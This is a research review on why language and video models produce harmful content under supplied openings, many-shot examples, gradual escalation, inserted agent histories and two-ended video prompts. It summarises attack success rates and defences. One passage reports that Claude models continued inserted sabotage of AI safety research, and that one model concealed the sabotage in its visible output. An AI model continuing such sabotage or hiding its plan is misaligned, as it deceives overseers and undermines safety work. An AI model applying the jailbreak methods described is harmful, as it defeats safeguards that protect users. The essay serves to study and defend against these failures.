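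They then silenced the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Silencing random heads in the same layers changed little. Because probabilities add up to one, other outputs had to become more likely when the correct letter became less likely. But the refusal word's increase equalled about a third of the letter's decrease, although it had held only about 3% of the probability not on the correct letter, so its increase looks more than proportional. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, and even in Llama a refusal remained very unlikely.

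The instruction to answer in a multiple-choice format overrides refusal, much as Wei and colleagues proposed when they described training to follow instructions overriding safety. This happens before the model has written any of the answer, so it cannot be staying consistent with what it has written. The result therefore weakens any argument that infers a coherence drive directly from competition between objectives. It also does not show whether the model had recognised the harm. Measured along the refusal direction, the internal states under multiple choice were close to those for harmless requests, but Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that a harm signal could still be present.

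### A supplied opening and an untouched request

In Kwon's experiments with simple prefilling, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but only 3% of them when its response was prefilled with a short agreeable opening. The harm signal at the request was equally strong in both cases.

The second half of that contrast could not have come out otherwise, as Kwon points out. Each token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an opening placed after the request leaves the request's state identical down to the last bit. What the probe adds is that the signal was strong to begin with. (The score is not just a count of alarming words either. Harmful requests with no obvious trigger words scored 0.98, the same as those that had them.)

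This reading was taken before the answer began, however. It shows that the information was available to the model as it wrote, since later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but not that the model was using it. Kwon therefore added the harm direction back into the internal states during the answer. Refusals rose to 48%, compared with 14% for other directions of the same size. On a separate set of requests, with a direction computed from different examples, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm direction evidently has some causal effect on refusal at that stage, though a fair part of the increase comes from disturbing the model at all.

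Replacing the whole state at the start of the answer brought refusals back to 100%, whether the new state came from a harmful request or a harmless one. The refusals therefore don't show that the model recognised the harm. Disrupting the continuation was enough to make it fall back on refusing.

The edit restored far more refusals when it was applied early. In a stretch made up of the supplied opening and 18 generated tokens, adding the harm direction over the first half restored about as many refusals as adding it throughout (42% and 41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. This fits shallow alignment, because a harm signal that arrived a dozen tokens into the answer had almost no effect. The edit also brought back refusals 86% of the time after a one-word opening, but no more than 12% of the time after a long one that promised detailed steps, which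 fits the idea that some openings commit a model more firmly than others.

### Cutting the link to the opening

The remaining question is whether the opening suppresses the response to harm that safety training installed, or whether the model simply continues the text as any language model would. Kwon's attention test is meant to distinguish these explanations.

When a model generates a token, each attention head gives every earlier token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

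weight on j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

Adding ln(1 − λ) to a token's score multiplies its term by 1 − λ. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the term, and setting λ = 1 removes it, so the remaining weights grow to add up to one again. Kwon did this to the tokens of the supplied opening while the model generated its first nine tokens. The opening normally received about 8% of the attention, so removing it raised all the other weights by about 9%.

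Removing any 8% of a model's attention might disrupt it, so for each prompt Kwon compared the opening with other tokens that together received nearly the same amount of attention. Matching the amount mattered because a few tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, attract far more attention than the opening, and removing them would disrupt the model much more.

In the chat model, cutting the link raised the refusal rate to 24%, while the matched cut left it at about 1%. Halving the attention had no effect, and neither did a full cut applied only to the later tokens. Phi-3-mini, a model from a different family, had nearly the same refusal rates (25% and 1%).

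The base model makes the test informative because it has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. If the opening worked by suppression, cutting the link should have made little difference in that model, but harmful content dropped at least as much as in the chat model. Kwon found the same effect in the 7-billion-parameter base model of the same family, where cutting the link lowered harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the matched cut left it at 66%. The opening therefore seems to work through ordinary continuation, which is the best evidence so far for the single-drive view.

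It doesn't exclude suppression altogether. A chat model could depend on the opening as a base model does and also have its refusal held down. Kwon looked for this by following where the probability went when the cut made the complying words less likely:

share going to refusal = rise in refusal words / fall in complying words

The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. Safety training had therefore left a tendency to refuse that persisted after the opening, but it was small, since the refusal words gained only 1.3 percentage points in total. Kwon could not determine whether the opening had been suppressing this tendency or whether the model merely shifts towards refusal when it loses track of the text. This part of the result fits the coverage view, on which better training would make the tendency much stronger even if the opening's influence on the model stayed the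 same.

The test cannot show how the opening affects the first generated token, because the state at the opening's last token determines that token before attention to the opening is cut. It therefore shows only how the opening keeps the model producing harmful content after that token. Most answers still contained no refusal after the cut, so attention to the opening is only one of the ways the opening affects the model.

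### Signs of harm during the answer

Kwon's probe read the request, but testing whether a model recognises harm in the text it is writing requires a reading from the answer itself. *HARC* took this reading in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by computing new harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. It compared three attacks that change the prompt.

Before the model began its answer, a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. A reworded request produced little sign of harm but some sign of refusal, and a request disguised as a programming task lowered both signals. Once the model was writing, its answers to the persona and reworded requests showed strong signals of both harm and refusal, close to those for plain harmful requests. The programming disguise produced only a moderate signal during the answer. The paper concludes that the model recognises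 harmful content while generating it, even when it missed the harm in the request, but that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the outcome.

Outside Anthropic's case, the reworded requests are the closest evidence of late recognition, but the measurement may overstate it. The harm direction for answers is the difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless answers, so a harmful answer will score highly even if the model merely represents what the text is about. The comparison also measures each attack at the token where its signals peak, which makes a strong signal more likely. "Recognition" here means that an observer can detect harm from the model's activity, and the model may not be treating that harm as a reason to stop.

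*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that several models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful content. The paper infers that awareness of the harm persists throughout the answer but is suppressed by the drive to produce coherent text. The disclaimers are some evidence for this, but people often end risky advice with a warning, so a model trained on such text could add one just because it has learned that pattern.

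If the readings are right, the harm can often be detected inside the model while it continues, but this internal signal isn't effectively connected to stopping. That is compatible with both the single-drive view and the coverage view, which differ on whether training can build the connection without weakening the tendency to continue. Harmful requests disguised as programming fit both views less well, because the model seems to recognise less of the harm in them.

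### How far small models can settle it

Most of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, because the experiments require many runs and access to a model's internal activity. Some of the findings also hold in larger models. *HARC* found the same separation between harm and refusal at 70 billion parameters, at about the same relative depth. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, Kwon found that an opening reduced refusals from 100% to 15% while the harm probe stayed at 0.96.

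Other findings changed with model size. After the same kind of opening, the Qwen2.5 chat models still refused 3% of requests at 1.5 billion parameters, 5% at 3 billion and 24% at 7 billion. Three models from one family are too few to establish a general trend, and Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were generally no safer when an attacker could choose among many openings. The attention test also gave a different result at 7 billion. Cutting the link still removed harmful content from the chat model's answers but no longer restored refusals. The model refused 20% of requests with the cut and 24% without it. Whether cutting the link restores refusals seems to vary from model to model.

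Asvin G. and Lindsey's results give a further reason to doubt that large models would behave like Kwon's. The difference they found in how assistant models process their own text was roughly absent in the smallest models they tested. A model that distinguishes its own words from inserted ones might be constrained less by a supplied opening, or constrained differently, and tests on small models would not show this.

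Ordinary continuation is enough to make a model extend a harmful opening, because it does so in base models, which have no refusal to overcome. This doesn't establish how much of the failure it explains in a large commercial model. The internal evidence there comes mainly from one case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began answering a disguised request and stopped complying after a sentence.

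## Whether examples and earlier turns act like a forced opening

Examples of compliance placed earlier in the prompt leave the first word of the answer to the model, which prefilling does not, but some models still comply after enough examples. This might be the model's tendency to stay coherent acting on a larger scale, so that it adds one more exchange to a series much as it adds one more sentence to a paragraph. Or the model might be learning something from the examples and applying it to a new request, which would be a different process and could need a different remedy.

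### Examples as evidence about the speaker

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to coherence in the training text. Most documents keep to one subject and one format, so to predict them well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its early sentences. If one line gives Albert Einstein's nationality and the next gives Gandhi's, the document is most likely a set of short biographies, and a line that starts with Marie Curie's name should continue with her nationality.

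In their formula, a "concept" is whatever hidden property gives a document its character:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. By Bayes' rule, each concept's weight is proportional to how probable the concept was before the prompt, times how probable the prompt is under that concept. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant in a transcript is one that answers harmful requests, and each example of compliance is twice as probable from such an assistant as from an ordinary one. Five examples raise the probability to about 3%, ten to about 51% and fifteen to about 97%.

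Xie and colleagues prove that a model given enough examples infers the right concept, even though a list of unrelated examples looks unlike ordinary text. Each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the odd format. The proof assumes that documents come from a fairly simple statistical process and that the model has learned this process perfectly. Small models trained on artificial text of this kind did learn from examples, and the shared hidden concepts in their training documents were crucial to this. The work did not concern harmful content.

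If the account is right, the two explanations overlap. Models learn from context because they have learned to be coherent, so momentum and the tendency to continue a supplied opening both come from the same training. With an opening, the model stays coherent with an answer whose course is already fixed. Examples about other requests only change the model's estimate of who is speaking, and safety training sets the starting point for that estimate.

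### The many-shot power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in models from 2023 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They began each prompt with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to comply. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to work on all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

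To follow the effect where success was still rare, they measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability of a given harmful answer. It fell with the number of examples n as a power law:

loss = C × n^(−α) + K

The loss approaches a floor, K, which can be zero. If K is zero, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The constant C sets the line's intercept, and the exponent α sets its slope.

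An invented example shows why the distinction matters. The loss is 4 divided by the square root of n, so C is 4 and α is 0.5, and the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−loss). The table compares this case with one where training has doubled C and one where it has halved α.

| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
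| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

Doubling C makes the model look much safer in a test with one example, but an attacker can get the original result by using four times as many examples. Halving α doesn't change the result with one example, but an attacker would then need 65,536 examples to reach 78%.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. They then trained models to give harmless responses to this attack, using prompts with up to ten examples. When they tested the supervised version on prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept had again risen while the exponent stayed about the same. Because the model now gave harmless answers by default, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer had any effect, but harmful examples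 still influenced its answers.

The loss is calculated for one exact text, and it was above 100 for some of the longer answers. The law is therefore a better description of how fast the likelihood of harm grows than of the share of answers a reader would call harmful.

Harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, which Anil and colleagues take as some evidence that momentum and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. They worried that preventing one would damage the other. Two of their other results suggest that the model draws inferences from the examples rather than simply continuing a pattern. Examples from one narrow category of harm did not make the model comply with a request from another category, but a varied set did. This makes sense if a narrow set is evidence only that the assistant has one particular failing. And when they surrounded a prompt of 205 examples with a written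 warning to the model, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, which would be surprising if the model were only continuing the pattern.

### What safety training leaves in place

On the Bayesian reading, a higher intercept with an unchanged slope means safety training lowered the prior on a harmful speaker without changing the effect of new evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by fitting a formula with separate terms for the prior and the effect of evidence. The fitted prior on harmful behaviour was lower in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version. With enough examples, both versions still came to favour that behaviour almost completely.

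Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Across seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as the Bayesian ones. Their toy-model experiments also count against treating the result as a law of training, because preference training changed the models' knowledge of each task as well as the prior, and larger models needed more supervised training before the prior moved. They suggest that developers may use too little computation for safety training, compared with pretraining, to do more than shift the prior.

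Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, add a prediction about when the change comes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in the manner of some persona, such as a psychopathic one. Their formula for the log-odds that the model adopts the persona is

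log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b the starting point and γ the weight of the evidence. The exponent is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is about 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The curve is S-shaped, so a model can seem unaffected for a long time and then change quickly. If training lowers b to −12, the tipping point moves from 36 examples to 144, the same fourfold delay as in the power-law example.

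The formula closely predicted the model's average behaviour on held-out data (correlation 0.98). Bigelow and colleagues could also move the tipping point by pushing the model's internal state along a direction for the persona, as if they had changed b. This is better evidence for the inference account than curve-fitting alone, because two quite different interventions combined as the formula predicts. However, the model gave single-word answers, and adopting a persona on a questionnaire differs considerably from writing out a harmful procedure.

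### Newer models and a flatter slope

Success rates do not always change smoothly as examples are added. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with up to 128 examples, and the largest with more. The success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 10% with no examples to zero with four, then rose to 92% with 128. In the 14-billion model, it peaked at 75% with four examples and was 4% or less from eight onwards. In the 72-billion model, it reached 26% with two examples in one of three tests, but was 6% or less in all three from eight examples onwards, and zero with 2,048.

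Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, and expected them to be more vulnerable. In Qwen2.5, the larger models were less vulnerable. Perhaps they took a long run of harmful requests as a sign of an attack, which would also be inference from context, but with a different conclusion. The rates alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

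Later training has also changed the slope. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad answers that end with a good one. Only the final answer in each run counted towards the loss, so the model was trained to break the pattern. The table gives the percentage of responses that two judge models found appropriate after 48 bad examples (28 for the third set).

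| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 54–56 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 | 99 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 78–79 | 96 |
| Insulting the user | 3–4 | 97–100 |

The slope became much flatter, and on some sets it vanished. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because half of their runs used imitation role markers (the tags that separate the user's turns from the assistant's), which forced the model to learn something more general. The lengths of the runs used in training and testing may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on more, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of 8 to 49 harmful exchanges, or up to 65 insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their model generalised to new sets of requests, but they did not test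 whether it generalised to longer runs, partly because it could take in only about 8,000 tokens. They estimated that on the first set, where some slope remained, the model would begin to fail at around 256 examples.

After training, the model did as well as before on a number task that it could learn only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But judges preferred the untrained model's replies in long harmless conversations, by 53% to around 20% on one set, apparently for their style. So a model can keep its ability to learn from examples without learning harmful behavior from them, at least at the lengths used in training.

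### Escalation over a conversation

Examples in a many-shot prompt are independent of one another, whereas the earlier turns in gradual escalation all lead towards a single goal. The user starts with something harmless and moves towards that goal in small steps, often building on the model's last reply.

Spreading a goal over several turns helps an attacker. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a simulated user pursued the same harmful aims either in one request or over a planned conversation, and all three assistants gave much more harmful help in the conversations. Safety also declines when the user just persists. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the harmful objective fixed over long exchanges and found that good behaviour on the first turn did not guarantee good behaviour later.

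Some of the apparent effect of earlier turns may come from repetition alone, since a ten-turn conversation gives the model ten chances to comply. To isolate the influence of earlier turns, a study would have to compare the tenth turn with the first turns of ten separate conversations.

The rival explanation is that each step looks harmless on its own, so nothing triggers a refusal. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for evidence inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers". This training disrupts the model's internal activity when it produces harmful text. It had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated escalation, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt, still succeeded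 54.2% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

They then took five successful conversations and kept the final harmful reply fixed while varying how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. A classifier trained on single exchanges used the model's internal activity to label each token of the reply as harmful or benign. It labelled fewer tokens harmful as the model saw more of the conversation, and the first added turn usually produced the largest drop. The classifier rated the same words as more harmful when they followed a direct request.

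A year later, Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three kinds of escalation on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared each model's internal state at the end of the user's message in harmful and harmless conversations. The internal states became easier to tell apart as the conversation went on. The signal was strongest when the model had the whole history in view, so it did not come from the last message alone. As a rough stand-in for refusal, they used the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. It was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated harmful conversations from harmless ones.

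The two results can both be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a classifier trained only on single exchanges, and they acknowledge that it might be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. Husieva and Alvarez computed their clearest direction from the final turns of conversations like the ones they tested. A model could represent the harm in a form that a detector built for single requests misses. The model's refusal training also relies largely on single requests, so it might miss the harm in the same way.

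Early turns probably look harmless, since Husieva and Alvarez could only weakly distinguish them from harmless ones. By the later turns, the harm is often detectable, but the models still don't refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found something similar with prefilling. However, neither study of escalation tested causes, and later messages may be easier to classify just because they are more explicit. The three kinds of escalation also moved the models' internal states in rather different directions, so this form of momentum may involve more than one fault.

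Safety training can reduce harmful responses to escalation. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), the unmodified R1 reasoning models responded harmfully in 52.5% of cases, compared with 32.5%, 22.5% and 15% after three different kinds of safety training. The model with the lowest rate was trained with the paper's own method and tended to refuse at the turn where the conversation began to shift, which is a different skill from abandoning a harmful answer halfway.

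### Agents placed partway through a task

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example to edit files or run programs. Its context fills up with its own past actions, so the tendency to continue what came before could matter more for agents than for chat models. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulated office workspace and a series of requests that began with routine file edits and later included a risky one, such as weakening an approval rule. They counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state, regardless of what the agent said. Across 157 such series, the failure rate was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%.

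Those rates are high, but the overall figure does not show that the routine edits caused them. An agent might have made the same change if the risky request had come first. The earlier turns were also harmless, so continuing them did not by itself mean continuing harmful content.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a closer parallel to prefilling. The tested model plays a research agent inside an AI company. A separate model first generates a realistic attempt to sabotage safety research, including both reasoning and actions. The testers cut this record off at various points and give it to the tested model as its own task history. The tested model can then expose and correct the sabotage or continue it.

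| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

None of the four models sabotaged research when they started from a clean history, so the inserted record seems to have led three of them to do so. The rates are far below those for prefilled answers in open models. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from better training, because the tasks are so different and all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. The figures also count only active continuation, so they exclude cases where a model dropped the sabotage without reporting it.

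When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its visible output contradicted its reasoning in 65% of cases by presenting the work as benign. The figure was 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Hiding a covert plan is consistent with continuing it, but that can't fully explain Mythos Preview's behavior, because the other two models mostly continued without hiding the plan. UK AISI is unsure of the cause. It also points out that such histories could arise without an attacker, when one model takes over a task that another has begun.

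### How far the comparison with prefilling holds

A forced opening takes far less text to work than examples do. Five tokens of a harmful answer were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful text 42% of the time in Qi and colleagues' test, while twenty complete examples produced none from the same model in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The tests also used different judges and requests, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap. The gap is expected on the inference account, because examples about other requests are less direct evidence about an answer than its own first words, so the model needs many of them to overcome a low prior.

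Apparent authorship has a less consistent effect. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, the slope stayed about the same and the attack seemed, if anything, more effective, even though *Self-Correction Bench* showed that models are much slower to correct an error in their own turn than the same error in a user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues put an entire escalating conversation into a single user message, and the model's internal activity on the final reply barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, replacing the real role markers with imitations removed nearly all harmful answers on Ackerman and Panickssery's three sets of harmful requests, even before they trained the model further. They suspect that the small model failed to parse the unfamiliar markers. If so, the model has to recognise the examples as an assistant's behaviour but doesn't have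 to take them for its own.

The training that helps seems fairly specific to the form of attack. Training a model to break off a long run of bad examples worked against such runs, while circuit breakers did well against single prompts but poorly against escalation. This suggests that different attacks need separate remedies, but the comparison is incomplete because Ackerman and Panickssery did not test their trained model on a supplied opening. If the model also proved better at abandoning a harmful answer that someone else had begun, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

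## Whether video interpolation is the same failure

A supplied opening, a half-written document and a run of examples all come before the text the model adds. In video interpolation, the given material lies on both sides of the gap, and if the most plausible footage connecting the two sides is harmful, the model has to generate it to keep the video coherent. Filling gaps is an ordinary product feature. According to the *Sora System Card*, OpenAI's first video model could extend an existing video or fill in missing frames.

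### All the frames at once

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from video. To make a clip, the software starts from pure noise, and the model removes some of it at each of a series of steps. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, write one step as

p(z_{t−1} | z_t, d)

where z is a compressed version of the whole clip, t counts down to zero, and d is everything the user has specified. Each step works on the whole clip under the same condition, so a description of the last frame shapes the middle frames as directly as a description of the first one does.

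A second end can change the middle a great deal. By Bayes' rule,

p(middle | start, end) ∝ p(middle | start) × p(end | start, middle)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that 1% of videos that begin with a whole vase show it falling. Suppose also that 90% of the videos with a fall end with the vase in pieces, but only 0.01% of the others do. Given the beginning alone, the probability of a fall is 1%. Given both ends, it is about 99%, although neither end shows a fall. A language model that continues an opening has only the first factor to go on.

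A refusal uses the same vocabulary as a harmful answer, so a language model can switch to one at any token. A video model that denoises all the frames together has no comparable point to stop, because halfway through the process it has a noisy version of the entire clip rather than a finished first half. It also has no output that means refusal unless its developers train one.

Streaming generators are an exception. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, studied one that makes 81 frames in seven chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. Each chunk depends on a stored record of the earlier ones. Once the record includes a harmful chunk, later chunks tend to be harmful too, even if the user's instructions change. This is much closer to text continuation than interpolation is, and the software could stop between any two chunks.

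### Harmless-looking ends and harmful clips

Two attack studies from 2026 found that commercial systems often produce harmful video when given a beginning and an end that both look acceptable. Both studies described the beginning and end in a text prompt rather than supplying pictures. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came out in March, and Peng and colleagues published similar results in July. Each team used 700 requests from the benchmark T2VSafetyBench, 50 from each of its 14 categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful video.

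| Study | System | Plain request | Strongest earlier method | Two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pixverse V5 | 28 | 45 | 52 |
| | Hailuo 02 | 33 | 48 | 60 |
| | Kling 2.1 Master | 35 | 46 | 49 |
| | Seedance 1.0 Pro | 34 | 44 | 45 |
| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 69.6 |
| | Sora 2 | 32.7 | 52.3 | 60.4 |
| | Seedance | 36.1 | 51.4 | 61.3 |
| | Kling v1 | 35.3 | 56.0 | 64.6 |

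The gain over the strongest earlier method ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points in the March study and averaged about 10 points (18.6% in relative terms) in the July study. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge one frame from every half second of a five-second clip, and counted the clip as harmful if any frame was. Peng and colleagues showed GPT-5 one frame per second together with the prompt. An unsafe frame anywhere in the clip could count, so a success doesn't by itself show that the harm came in the middle.

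The absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons within one study are more informative. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, also sent Sora 2 plain requests from the same benchmark, 50 per category, and got harmful videos from 90.7% of them, compared with 32.7% for Peng and colleagues. Human raters agreed with the higher figure in Zou and colleagues' sample.

Even those comparisons can mislead if one method gets more tries. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated search that seemed to succeed on 46.7% of requests when scored on the videos that had guided it. On new videos, made from different starting noise, it succeeded 7.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues averaged about 2.5 videos per request. If a plain request to Veo 3.1 succeeds 39.2% of the time, two independent tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time, and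 three 78% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so repetition helps less than this, and the strongest earlier method also learned from previous videos. But some of the advantage over plain requests could come from the extra tries.

### Whose refusal it is

Language models usually refuse because they were trained to, but it is often unclear whether a video generator would refuse anything. Chen and colleagues list three open models, Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, as having no filter before or after generation. Peng and colleagues added outside filters to Wan2.2 when they tested an open model. Without a filter or refusal training, such a generator would presumably make the harmful video when asked outright, so there would be no safeguard for the two end frames to bypass.

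Commercial systems block requests mainly through programs separate from the generator. Chen and colleagues list Pixverse and Seedance as filtering both the prompt and the finished video, and Hailuo and Kling as filtering only the video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that can block a prompt before generation and a reasoning model that can block the video afterwards. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's card for an image generator, calls the first kind of check "upstream refusals", which can be confusing because classifiers make the decision before the request reaches the generator. *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes much the same arrangement for a later version.

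Some commercial generators may have learned to avoid harm. OpenAI filtered Sora 2's training data and tested its safeguards on the output of a "helpful-only version" of the video model. That phrase suggests that the released version differs in some way, though the system card describes no training to refuse. For most video systems, the public evidence best fits a model that has not learned to refuse, combined with a filter that let the content through.

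### Whether the ends already imply the event

Anyone who reads about a whole vase and then a broken one knows roughly what happened. On this rival reading, supplying the start and end of a video amounts to requesting the event between them. The generator carries out that request, and the mistake is the filter's failure to infer the event. The coherence drive would explain how the generator arrives at the event, but not why the system allowed it.

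Peng and colleagues' results by category give this reading some support. In three of T2VSafetyBench's categories, the harm depends on how a scene develops over time. If the pressure from both ends made the method work, those categories should have gained the most. The table gives averages over the four systems, in per cent.

| Category | Plain request | Strongest earlier method | Two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
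| Pornography | 25.5 | 35.5 | 72.0 |
| Sequential action | 50.0 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| Dynamic variation | 35.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| Coherent contextual | 27.5 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

Compared with the earlier method, the biggest gain by far was in pornography, where explicit wording is especially likely to trigger a filter, while sequential action gained nothing. The earlier method also spread the harm over a sequence of scenes, so it may already have had much of the benefit of doing so. But compared with plain requests, pornography gained 46.5 points and sequential action only 16.

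Cao, Guo and colleagues found that a request for a harmful sequence of actions can succeed without special wording. They put the open model LTX-Video behind a keyword filter and a checker that scored eight frames per clip. They then generated four clips for each of 52 sequential-action requests, worded exactly as in the benchmark. For 32.7% of the requests, at least one clip passed both filters and showed the harmful action. Three ways of rewording the requests brought no statistically clear increase in that rate, which suggests that the weak point in this set-up was the filtering.

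Chen and colleagues' results fit the rival reading less well. Their largest gain over the earlier method, 12 points, was on Hailuo, which they list as having no prompt filter. A missed inference at the prompt can't explain that gain, although Hailuo's output filter may have failed. If it did, order was not the problem, because GPT-4o found the harm in single frames that the output filter could also have checked.

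Generators also appear to add harm that nobody asked for. Cao, Ding and colleagues wrote plainly harmless requests about risky settings. Their automated judge found harm in 23.8% of the resulting videos, compared with 2.7% for ordinary footage. Zou and colleagues give the example of two men arguing heatedly in a parking lot, which a model may turn into a fight because arguments in video often lead to one. A prompt filter could at best estimate the chance of a fight, since the prompt allows other outcomes.

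The rival reading is therefore probably right when the first and last frames leave only one sensible path between them, and less so when they leave several. A filter that inspects each input separately can also miss a harmful combination. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which tests models that start from a picture and a text prompt, points out that a first frame showing hands beside a knife can lead to a video of cooking or of self-harm, depending on the text.

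An experiment could distinguish between the two readings without using harmful material. Researchers would train an open video model to return a blank clip whenever someone asks for a breaking object, and confirm that it reliably does so for plain requests. They would then give it pairs of opening and closing scenes that imply a break more or less strongly, such as a whole vase and its pieces, or a whole vase and an empty table. People who saw only these scenes would estimate how likely it was that something broke in between. For each pair, the model would generate many clips from fresh noise, with the scenes described in text in some trials and supplied as fixed first and last frames in others.

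If the model returned a blank clip for the obvious pairs as reliably as for plain requests, two-sided pressure would not be defeating its refusal, and the commercial failures would look like a filter problem. If it filled in the break, it would have much the same weakness as a language model with a supplied opening. A high rate of breaks in pairs where people expected few would mean that the generator was adding the event itself. The researchers should also run two text filters on the same pairs, one that reads the ends as written and one that first writes out what probably happens between them. If only the second filter caught the obvious pairs, the first would be missing them because it does not infer what happens in between.

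### Language models that fill gaps

Some language models work under the same two-sided constraint and have learned to refuse, so they test the analogy better than any current video system. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, generate text by diffusion. An answer starts as a row of masked positions. At each step the model predicts a token for every masked position, using all the text on both sides, and the software keeps some of those predictions. Someone can therefore put harmful text at several places in an answer and leave gaps for the model to fill. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) reported early on that these models fill such gaps to fit the surrounding text, even when the result is harmful.

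Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (*A2D*, 2025) compared this with plain requests and supplied openings, using harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They also compared four kinds of further training, including ordinary refusal training and their own method, A2D. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the original models, and for the models after refusal training and after A2D.

| Model | Plain request | Supplied opening | Gaps to fill |
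|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| LLaDA, more refusal training | 5.0 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Dream | 0.2 | 64.0 | 84.4 |
| Dream, more refusal training | 0.0 | 34.4 | 85.4 |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

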